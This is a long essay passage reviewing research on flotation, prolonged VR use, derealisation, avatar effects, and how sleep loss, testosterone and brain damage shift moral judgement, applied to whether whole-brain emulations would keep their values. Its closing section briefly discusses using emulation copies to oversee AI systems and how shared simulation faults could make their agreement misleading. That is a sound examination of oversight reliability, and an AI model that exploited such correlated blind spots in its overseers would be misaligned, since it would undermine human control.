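Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, tested 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders, 46 of whom were also depressed. After one hour in a flotation pool, their anxiety had fallen by more than two standard deviations. That would be a remarkably large effect for a drug, but the study had no control group of patients, and anyone might feel calmer after an hour's rest in warm water that they expected to be relaxing.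 Jonsson and Kjellgren (2016), in *Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, compared 25 people with generalised anxiety who had twelve sessions with 25 on a waiting list. In the treated group, anxiety fell, 37 percent no longer met the criteria for the disorder, and participants reported less difficulty regulating their emotions. But everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and people on a waiting list may not expect to improve.

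In a larger trial, *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (2024), 75 anxious and depressed people were assigned six sessions in a pool or in a reclining chair. Those assigned to the pool attended 85 percent of their sessions, or 89 percent if they could choose how long and how often to float. The trial mainly tested whether patients would keep coming, so it is better evidence of whether they could tolerate flotation than of how well it works. The high attendance does suggest that most of them didn't find floating frightening.

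Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) re-examined Orne and Scheibe's finding in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* because many people had come to see reduced stimulation as beneficial rather than harmful. Soft music in a flotation centre's lobby gives visitors reason to expect calm, just as the panic button gave Orne and Scheibe's men reason to expect trouble.

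Expectation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the McGill students spent days in their cubicle and floaters usually spend about an hour in the pool. An hour without news, noise or other people can relieve an anxious person, but by the third day there is no recent stimulation left to recover from. Floaters also know when the session will end. Choice matters too. The McGill students could leave at any time, and most soon did, so being free to leave did not make the cubicle pleasant, though it may have kept the experience from becoming much worse.

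Flotation also makes people notice their heartbeat and breathing more, because they have nothing to see or hear. *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* examines this in people who are usually frightened by such sensations, and the quiet of the pool seems to let them attend to their bodies without panicking. An emulation might instead have plenty to look at and a poorly simulated heart, so the calm of floaters is little evidence that internal bodily sensations can safely be left out. It does suggest that an emulated person could spend an hour in a dark, empty simulation without harm, provided that she had agreed to it and knew when it would end.

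### Days in a headset

Virtual reality is a better model of the input most emulations would receive, because its sights and sounds are plentiful but artificial. In 2014 Frank Steinicke and Gerd Bruder described a self-experiment in which one of them spent 24 hours in virtual reality, working, watching films and sleeping. He took short breaks about every two hours and ate during them. He felt sicker after moving around in the virtual world and better after resting. Several times he was unsure whether he was in the real world or the virtual one, and he confused objects and events from the two.

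Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues (2019), in *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, kept two people in a headset for 12 hours and measured their sickness every hour. Both had some symptoms throughout and felt worse seven hours in. The artist Thorsten Wiedemann stayed in for 48 hours. He told Vice (*48 Hours in VR*) that he had no nausea, headaches or burning eyes, but that he had a panic attack after the 25th hour and nearly gave up. These few cases can't establish how often such things happen, but they show that people can panic even when physically comfortable, and that sickness can increase hours after someone seems to have settled in.

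The most thorough study is *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022). University staff did their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in an Oculus Quest 2 headset and another five at a desk with a similar screen and the same keyboard. Half did the headset week first. Of the 18 people who started, two dropped out on their first day in the headset. One had a migraine brought on by the headset's weight, and the other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours.

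| Measure | Headset week | Desk week |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator sickness (0 to about 236) | 34.3 | 9.2 |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 46.5 | 34.4 |

Biener and colleagues also reported that anxiety was 19 percent higher in the headset and negative mood was slightly higher. Positive mood and heart rate did not clearly differ.

A sickness score of 34.3 is bad by a common rule of thumb. Researchers calculate the score by asking people to rate 16 symptoms from 0 to 3, adding up the ratings in three overlapping groups of symptoms, and multiplying the total by 3.74. A score of 34.3 therefore takes about 9 points. Some symptoms count twice, so five to nine slight symptoms, such as mild eye strain and a mild headache, could be enough. The rule of thumb comes mostly from military simulators, where the standard may be stricter than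 office work needs. The average also doesn't show the large differences between people, because it excludes the two who dropped out.

Nine of the 16 who finished liked being cut off from distractions, but three found it a bit scary not to know who else was in the room. Three preferred the headset week overall. When Biener and colleagues asked about after-effects a week later, most participants reported nothing important. One woman had sometimes felt over the weekend that she was still wearing the headset, and another participant had been sleepy and dizzy for about two hours. Two were amazed at how detailed the real world looked.

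### Months of use

Many of the scores improved within a day or two, which could mean people's brains were adapting or only that the headset was less bad than they had feared. Video of the same people suggests they at least adapted their behaviour. *Hold Tight* (Biener, Farzinnejad and colleagues, 2024) analysed 559 hours of this video and found that participants adjusted the headset 46 percent less often by the fifth day. They took it off 31 percent less often, but left it off for 41 percent longer each time. The headset disrupted their eating and drinking but not their conversations with people nearby.

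A week is still a short time in which to look for changes in personality. Biener, Winston and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used an Apple Vision Pro regularly for at least six months for *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (2025). Four wore it for at least five hours every day, and some for up to eight. Six had grown used to its weight, though one still got a headache after an hour. Only one felt isolated while wearing it, and he did not mind. Eight thought it made them more productive.

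These ten had bought an expensive device and kept using it, so the group excluded people who had given up because they felt ill or lonely. They could also switch to a live view of the room, and usually did when others were around. Their families also felt some of the strain. One man kept turned off the display that shows his eyes to other people, which sometimes led to arguments with his wife. Nobody gave the ten a personality test, and none of them had gone without real food, sleep or company.

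There is still little research on longer periods. In *Real Virtuality* (2016), Madary and Metzinger wrote that nobody knew the psychological effects of long immersion, because experiments usually lasted minutes. They listed psychological change that the user does not notice among the possible risks. *Usage Matters* (2026) still describes sessions of several hours and use over several weeks as underexplored, and it deals with how present people feel in a virtual world rather than their character. Paulon, Cheiran and colleagues had seven participants and a limit of three hours in their 2025 study, *VR sickness analysis of long-term exposure to immersive Virtual Reality environments*.

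### Feeling unreal afterwards

After taking off a virtual reality headset, some people feel detached from themselves (depersonalisation) or feel that the world around them is not quite real (derealisation). Brown University VR Wiki's *VR and Reality Dissociation* summarises a 2010 study in which Frederick Aardema and colleagues tested 30 people before and after a session in virtual reality. These feelings increased after the session, and the participants felt less present in the real world.

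Dolan (2022), in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization*, describes a larger experiment with a comparison group. Carina Peckmann and colleagues had 80 healthy people play the fantasy game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. Feelings of unreality rose in both groups, but more in the headset group. The feelings were mild and were gone by the next day.

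Regular use does not seem to make these feelings build up. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 users and found no straight-line relationship between hours of use over six months and symptoms. Symptoms were more common in newer users. This suggests that people get used to virtual reality, but users who felt unreal may have stopped using it and so missed the survey. Symptoms were also more common in people who had longer sessions and in those who felt more strongly that the virtual body was their own.

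The last two findings are less reassuring for an emulation, because its session would never end and it would have no other body. But headset users feel unreal when they return to the ordinary world and find that it differs from the virtual one. An emulation would make only one such change, at the start, so it might feel odd for a few weeks and then never again. Unlike headset users, it would also have a reason for the feeling, because its surroundings would be simulated. If an emulated woman says that her kitchen seems unreal, she may be describing a symptom, or she may just mean that the kitchen is simulated. A doctor could try to tell which by asking how she feels towards herself and other people, since knowing that her kitchen is simulated gives her no reason to feel detached from her husband.

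### Acting like one's avatar

A virtual body might alter someone's behaviour even if every signal from it were perfect. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people virtual bodies, or avatars, of different attractiveness and let them see themselves in a virtual mirror. People with attractive avatars then stood closer to a stranger and shared more about themselves. In a second experiment, people with tall avatars bargained harder over money, while those with short ones were about twice as likely to accept an unfair offer. The stranger could not see these differences, so the change in behaviour must have begun with the people using the avatars. Yee and Bailenson named this the Proteus effect, after a Greek god who could change his shape.

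One explanation for why avatars change people's behavior is self-perception, the theory that people work out what they are like partly by observing themselves as an outsider would. Someone who sees a tall avatar in the mirror infers that they are confident and acts that way. Others think that the avatar merely brings certain ideas to mind, as a picture of a tall person might. The self-perception theory predicts a stronger effect when people feel that the avatar is their own body, as an emulation presumably would.

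In 2020 Rabindra Ratan and colleagues pooled 46 experiments and found an average correlation of between 0.22 and 0.26 between the avatar's characteristics and the user's behaviour or attitudes. With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference in standard deviations of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives about 0.45 to 0.54. The average person with a confident-looking avatar would then act more confidently than roughly 67 to 71 percent of people with a plain one. A later analysis by some of the same researchers found larger effects in virtual reality than on ordinary screens. Avatars still account for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation between people, and the true figure may be smaller if journals have tended to publish the successes.

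Madary and Metzinger cite experiments in which virtual reality led people to save more for retirement and to show less racial bias on a test of quick associations. The finding on bias has not been consistent. In 2009 Victoria Groom and colleagues found more bias in people who had used a black avatar, perhaps because the setting, a job interview, called up stereotypes about who gets hired.

Such inconsistent results would be expected if an avatar's effect depends on what it means to the person. A standard body that was tall and handsome might make a shy man bolder, but it would do nothing for a man who had never associated height with confidence. Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, so they cannot show whether the shy man's boldness would fade as he got used to his new appearance or become a habit as people responded to it. Programmers could find out by giving him back his own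 height after a year. They could also avoid the problem by copying his original appearance, which is much easier than copying his glands. His way of moving would be harder to copy and might matter as much, since Madary and Metzinger think it plausible that a person's movements are closely related to their personality.

### What headset users keep

Someone in a headset still has a real heart, stomach and sense of balance. These are mostly a comfort, but the sense of balance also causes much of the sickness. When a seated user walks through a virtual forest, their eyes detect movement but their inner ears don't. Programmers could avoid this conflict in an emulation by calculating the view and the balance signals from the same simulated step. An emulation would also have no half-kilogram device pressing on its face. The nausea and neck pain of Biener's office workers are therefore a poor basis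 for predicting how an emulated mind would feel, unless its balance signals arrived late or its designers left them out.

Biener's participants had other comforts that an emulation would lack. They took off the headset for lunch, smelled their coffee and went home in the evening. People who permanently lose their sense of smell often enjoy food less, worry about whether they smell bad and feel more distant from their partners, and some become depressed. An emulation without smell might have the same problems, though it would not need to worry about failing to notice gas leaks or spoiled milk.

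The loss of touch is much rarer, but one case is well known. In 1971 Ian Waterman, a 19-year-old English butcher, had an illness that destroyed the nerve fibres for touch and limb position everywhere below his neck. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his muscles worked, but at first he could not even sit up. Over many months he learned to move by watching his limbs. He later worked and married, but he had to concentrate on every movement and would fall if the lights went out. His case suggests that a determined person can keep their character without touch, but only with a constant effort that leaves less attention for other things.

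The most important difference may be that an emulation could not end the experience by taking off a headset. Wiedemann got through his panic attack knowing that he could stop, and the McGill students could quit whenever they wanted. Prisoners in solitary confinement have no such choice, and many describe anxiety, rage and hallucinations. In 2013 Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues reported, to their own surprise, that Colorado prisoners held in solitary for a year did not deteriorate more than other prisoners. Critics replied that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation and that prisoners may hide their symptoms. Prisoners have also lost many other freedoms, so it is hard to separate the effect of being unable to leave. Solitary confinement also differs from paralysis, in which a person may have company and a view outside but be unable to move towards either.

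Programmers could let an emulation pause herself whenever she liked and wake once someone had improved the smells or repaired the sky in her virtual environment. This would give her a partial escape that prisoners don't have, because the wait would seem to take no time. But she would have to trust someone to restart her, and people close to her, such as a husband, would keep aging while she was paused.

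## Do changed emotions become changed values?

An emulated woman who had lived for years with a poor body might be gloomier or more easily frightened than her original and still care about the same people and causes. Someone who expects her values to change as well can argue in three steps:

1. Altered signals from the body change what a person feels.
2. If the change in feeling lasts, it alters what the person notices, chooses and learns.
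3. Choices that a person repeats for long enough become settled values.

Research on hormones, lost sleep and false heartbeats gives the first step good support, but the other two have much less. If either fails, the woman could be miserable for years without any change in her values.

### Why she stopped visiting

Suppose the woman used to visit an elderly neighbour every Sunday but has stopped. She may feel guilty but be too exhausted to go, so she still holds the value but fails to act on it. She may have stopped thinking that lonely neighbours matter, which is a changed value. Or, after much reading and arguing, she may have come to think that distant strangers matter as much as neighbours, and now spends her Sundays raising money for them. That is also a changed value, but she endorses it and can give reasons her earlier self might have accepted.

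The neighbour sees the same thing in all three cases. Friends could learn more by giving the woman a month of rest. If she starts visiting again, she probably never stopped caring. They could also ask whether she would take a pill that made her want to go. She would probably take it if she were ashamed of staying away, but would see no point if she no longer cared.

It is harder to tell whether her reasons changed her mind, because people can find good reasons for a change that has some other cause. The books might not have persuaded her if her hormones had been normal. Nobody can check this in a living person, but programmers could give the books to a copy of her with normal hormones.

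### Less help after a bad night

*Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* (Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of whether tired people help less. In the first, 23 healthy adults answered questions about whether they would help other people, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. Their average score fell from 3.88 to 3.59 after the sleepless night, and 78 percent of them scored lower. They were less willing to help both strangers and friends.

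The fall in helping remained after the researchers allowed for changes in mood and in willingness to make an effort. This counts slightly against the three-step argument, because it suggests that lost sleep reduced helping in some way other than by changing mood. But the study included only 23 people, so the researchers could easily have missed part of mood's effect.

In the second study, 136 people kept sleep diaries at home for four days. They were less willing to help after nights of broken sleep, but the length of their sleep made no clear difference. The third study measured actual behavior, using more than 3 million online donations to an American charity. Many people lose an hour of sleep when the clocks go forward, and in the week after the change, donations were about 10 percent smaller than in the surrounding weeks. The study found no fall in Arizona and Hawaii, where the clocks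 stay the same, but the estimate for those two states was too imprecise to rule out a similar fall.

The evidence is stronger because three different methods gave results in the same direction, though the same team ran all three studies. *The new science of sleep* also cites work by other researchers in which losing an hour of sleep made people less likely to volunteer, sign petitions or vote.

A week after the clock change, donations were back to normal. Donors who had stopped caring about the charity were unlikely to start again so soon, so the clock change probably kept people from acting on values they still held. An emulation that slept badly every night would never get the chance to recover that these donors had.

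### Moral dilemmas without sleep

Studies of moral judgement usually use invented dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In a more disturbing version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call the bridge dilemma personal, because it involves hurting someone directly, and the lever dilemma impersonal. People who accept one death to prevent five give the utilitarian answer.

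William Killgore and colleagues gave 26 adults moral dilemmas when they were rested and again after 53 hours awake (*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, 2007). Without sleep, the volunteers took longer over personal dilemmas but not over other kinds. Those who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less in their willingness to accept solutions that went against their own moral beliefs. Killgore's view is that the results do not mean that tired people have worse moral beliefs, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine.

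*The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments* (Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues, 2012) found no change in 48 students' answers to moral dilemmas after one sleepless night. The students answered impersonal dilemmas slightly faster, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05). Killgore's volunteers had slowed down on personal dilemmas, so the effect on speed did not repeat either.

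In *Nighttime Ethics*, Dickinson (2026) used real money and registered the main predictions in advance. The study analysed data from 105 young adults who did three tasks online, once between 3 and 5 p.m. and once between 3 and 5 a.m. They rolled a die in private and reported a result worth up to $5. They also flipped a coin ten times and earned $1 for each head they reported, at another participant's expense. Finally, they faced trolley problems in which the people on the tracks stood for other participants' earnings.

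At night, people were more likely to claim the top payment for the die, where lying cost no other participant anything. They did not cheat more on the coins, reporting an average of 5.33 heads at night and 5.56 by day. Their trolley choices also stayed the same, though they took longer to make them. The die result is weak because it was the only one of seven measures to change clearly, and because claims of the top payment rose by about as much when people did the task a second time.

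Longer sleep loss may have a larger effect. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that people relied slightly less on moral principles during night work, and compares this with a larger drop among military cadets who slept 2.5 hours a night for five days. The cadets who relied on principles most at first showed the largest drop, but this may be partly because people with unusually high scores on one test tend to score lower on the next even if nothing about them has changed.

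*Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* directly tests whether a change in feeling alters choices. Sixty students judged dilemmas twice in one day, and some napped in between. Among those who napped, students with more of a certain brain rhythm during dreaming sleep found the harmful dilemmas more unpleasant afterwards, but their choices did not change.

Sleep loss might also make people less patient, so that they prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* covers three studies of this, none with more than 34 people, and the evidence is mixed.

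### Testosterone and the reasons behind an answer

A yes or no to the bridge dilemma doesn't reveal why the person gave it. A man who agrees to push may care a great deal about the five people, care little about the rule against killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains a method for telling these apart, called the CNI model. Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. The benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the costs, and a moral rule either forbids the action or demands it. From the pattern of answers they estimate C, a person's sensitivity to consequences, N, their sensitivity to moral norms, and I, their preference for inaction. When a rule forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the chance that the person acts is

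P(act) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

If C is 0.3 and both N and I are 0.5, the person acts in about 48 percent of such dilemmas. The figure rises to 58 percent if N falls to 0.2, if C rises to 0.44, or if I falls to 0.2. Programmers who counted only how often an emulation chose to act could not tell whether it had lost respect for rules, come to care more about saving lives, or just become more willing to act in general.

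In 2019 Skylar Brannon, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues used this method to study testosterone, giving 100 people a nasal spray containing the hormone and another 100 a placebo, then asking them about 24 dilemmas. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reports that the testosterone group was 0.46 standard deviations more sensitive to moral norms and less willing to break a rule for the greater good. Sensitivity to consequences did not clearly differ between the groups.

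People with naturally high testosterone showed the opposite pattern and were 0.44 standard deviations less sensitive to norms. UT Austin's *Testosterone has a Complicated Relationship with Moral Reasoning, Study Finds* reports the researchers' explanation that people with certain traits, such as psychopathy, tend to have high testosterone, but the hormone may not be what makes them indifferent to rules. If that is right, a programmer who used ordinary correlations to predict how testosterone would affect an emulation would get the direction wrong.

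Freitas and Osório rated this study highest for quality among the 20 they reviewed, but nobody has yet repeated its main result. They list three smaller trials, two with 20 women each and one with 30 men. One of the trials with women found more utilitarian answers to one type of dilemma, and the other two found no overall effect. The review's studies of stress and cortisol also conflict. Stress made people less altruistic in one laboratory's work and more altruistic in another's.

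A much larger trial measured generosity and fairness instead of moral judgement. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Testosterone doesn’t affect men’s economic decisions, large study shows* reports that 1,000 men took a single dose of testosterone or a placebo, waited 30 minutes and played games for money. The hormone had no significant effect on any of the nine main outcomes.

The testosterone trials used single doses, so they were too brief to show the hormone's slower effects or the effects of years at the wrong level.

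### When the damage is in the brain itself

Moral judgement changes much more clearly when part of the brain is missing. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Damasio's patients had lost. Disturbing pictures did not make them sweat normally, and nearly all of them had a severe loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt. These six people, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain judged the same 50 scenarios.

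All six patients and everyone else refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients differed from the others on 13 scenarios in which a horrible act would save lives, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of accepting such an act were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people accepted such acts 40 percent of the time, for example, the patients would accept them about 76 percent of the time.

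Patients with this damage can still state moral rules correctly. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that without an emotional reaction against the act, the six patients relied on rules they knew, including the rule that saving more people is better. It is hard to say whether their values changed. The patients may have kept their principles but lost the feeling that used to settle conflicts between them.

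This is the best replicated result on moral judgement considered here. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* cites several studies with the same pattern, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings in people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front of the brain. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, who were less willing than others to harm one person to save several and had stronger skin responses.

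But "less emotional" is too simple a description of Koenigs's patients. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that people with the same damage are unusually likely to reject unfair offers in games played for real money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. It adds that nobody knows how they would act in a real trolley dilemma.

An emulation with a poor body would still have the brain region these patients lost, but would lack some of the bodily reactions that the region triggers. People with pure autonomic failure are a closer comparison. Their social judgement is nearly normal, which suggests that losing the reactions impairs it much less than losing the region does.

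### From habits to values

No experiment has kept a bodily signal wrong for years and then measured what people valued, so evidence for the last step of the argument is indirect.

Changed emotions might change values through learning. The University of Ottawa's *Pulling an all-nighter?* describes research in which people who had missed a night's sleep were less pleased by winning and less upset by losing. If kindness also brought the emulated woman less pleasure, she might gradually learn to expect little from it, as she did from food when her hunger was frozen. But her weaker reactions would also make her slower to learn from bad experiences, so her values might change less than a rested person's.

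Other people can also make a change last. *Sleep loss causes social withdrawal and loneliness* (Ben Simon and Walker, 2018) found that people who had lost sleep withdrew from others, and that those who observed them became lonelier too. The paper proposes that this could become a cycle in which each side pulls further away. If the woman's colleagues had got used to leaving her alone, she would have fewer chances to care about anyone, even after the programmers repaired her sleep.

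Evidence from patients who suffered brain damage early in life suggests that emotion matters more for acquiring values than for keeping them. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, from the University of Iowa, describes people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 18. The researchers concluded that children need this region to learn to consider other people's welfare as well as their own. People who damage it as adults still know right from wrong. An emulated adult would have learned its values in a working body, so those values would be better protected than an emulated child's.

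Evidence on how serious illness or injury affects values is even thinner, because researchers would have to question people before anyone knew who would fall ill. Nobody seems to have done this with a general test of values. In a 2009 study of healthier people, Anat Bardi and colleagues followed several groups over time and found that values were fairly stable, but changed more in people whose lives had changed more. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall. That pattern could help programmers recognise a real change of values in an emulation, since random test errors would not follow it.

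Many survivors of cancer or accidents say that the experience taught them what matters. They may be right, but people are poor at measuring such changes in themselves. In 2009, Patricia Frazier and colleagues questioned students before and after a traumatic event, and found that the growth the students reported was only weakly related to how much their answers had changed.

### Whom relatives still recognise

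Relatives can notice changes that the person misses. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives, mostly spouses, of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS. They asked relatives partly because people with dementia are often unaware of their illness and may not remember what they used to be like.

| Average rating by relatives | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
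|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

All three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so severity does not explain why relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each symptom contributed to this impression. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and kindness, were the strongest predictor, with a standardised effect of 0.73. Difficulty with language had a small effect (0.15). Memory loss, depression, trouble with movement and changes in traits with little moral significance had no measurable effect.

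The ALS group is the most relevant to emulation, because the disease mainly removes control of the body. Relatives had first noticed symptoms about eight years earlier on average, yet most still saw the patient as the same person. This is some of the best long-term evidence that a failing body does not make people seem like strangers to their families, though nobody tested these patients' values before they became ill.

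In the survey, a wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may rate his honesty lower because of that feeling, and better statistics cannot fix this weakness. Strohminger and Nichols also recruited through online support groups, where people who are struggling may be more common.

If the result holds for emulations, an emulation could lose many memories and still seem like the same person to its family. A man who had completely forgotten his honeymoon might still seem like himself to his wife, but he would not if he remembered it all and had become callous. Researchers who want to preserve brains have mostly asked whether memories would survive.

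### Comparing copies

An emulation would allow a much better experiment than any of these, because programmers could start many copies from the same saved state:

1. Start 100 copies in separate but identical surroundings. Give 50 of them the usual body simulation and change one signal, such as cortisol, in the other 50.
2. After a year, give every copy the same tests.
3. Restore the signal in the changed copies, and test everyone again some months later.

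Since brains are probably chaotic, even the 50 copies with the usual body would drift apart, and some would end the year more generous than others. Any effect of cortisol has to stand out from this ordinary spread. If a test score has standard deviation s within each group of n copies, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

Suppose that generosity scores vary among identical copies with a standard deviation of 4, and the changed copies score 3 points lower on average. If each group has only one copy, the standard error of the difference is 5.7, so a gap of 3 could easily arise by chance. With 50 copies in each group, the standard error falls to 0.8, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

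If the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1 after the repair, two thirds of it came from a passing state. The remaining point could be a changed value, or a habit that the copies haven't had a chance to unlearn. The programmers could give them many chances to help someone and see whether the last point disappears too.

They would also need good tests. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose giving emulations a wide range of tests, including tests of attention, memory, language, movement, social understanding and helpful behaviour. They also suggest comparing versions of an emulation with different settings. The aim is to match the original person, not to score well, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia and, by the same standard, the emulation of a mean man should also be mean.

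Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded could itself change someone's personality, needs and goals, so they suggest running the first tests immediately afterwards, before the person has time to change in response to their new life. This would catch errors in the scan but miss any slow retraining by a faulty body. Comparing copies a year later would catch that retraining, and the upload itself wouldn't explain differences between the copies because they have all been through the same one.

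They consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". The comparison of copies is also limited, because it measures only the faults that the programmers introduce on purpose. If the standard body simulation already has too little thyroid hormone, all 100 copies will share the error. Only records from the original's life, or people who knew her, could reveal it.

The changed copies could not reliably judge their own change, any more than the anxious man who lowered his stress hormones could. A copy woken from the saved state, who has not lived through the year, would be a better judge. Programmers could show her what both groups did, without saying which was which, and ask whom she would trust to look after her children. She would not be neutral, since people tend to favour those who resemble them, and she might reject a change that she would have come to accept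 for good reasons. But the copies with the usual body have lived through the same year and read the same books, so if they have changed their minds in the same way, cortisol did not cause the change.

The experiment would be hard to justify if the researchers expected serious harm, because it would inflict the fault on fifty people. The original could consent before the scan, but each copy would also have to be free to stop.

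### Emulations as trusted thinkers

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that emulations could help control it. They propose scanning people with good judgement and running many copies to check the work of AI systems or think through difficult decisions. This appeals to them because a copied person would already have human values, while engineers have to train an AI to have them. Sceptics reply that emulation will probably arrive too late and cost too much, and that small errors in the simulated brain chemistry might produce someone who thinks as if drunk.

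A shift in values too small for a family to notice could matter a lot in this role. A committee of ordinary people can outvote one member who has become callous. But a thousand copies with the same faulty body simulation would tend to shift in the same direction, and their agreement would look like good evidence that they were right. Frequently restarting the copies from a rested state would limit the drift, but it would also keep any copy from thinking about a question for years, which the hardest questions may need.
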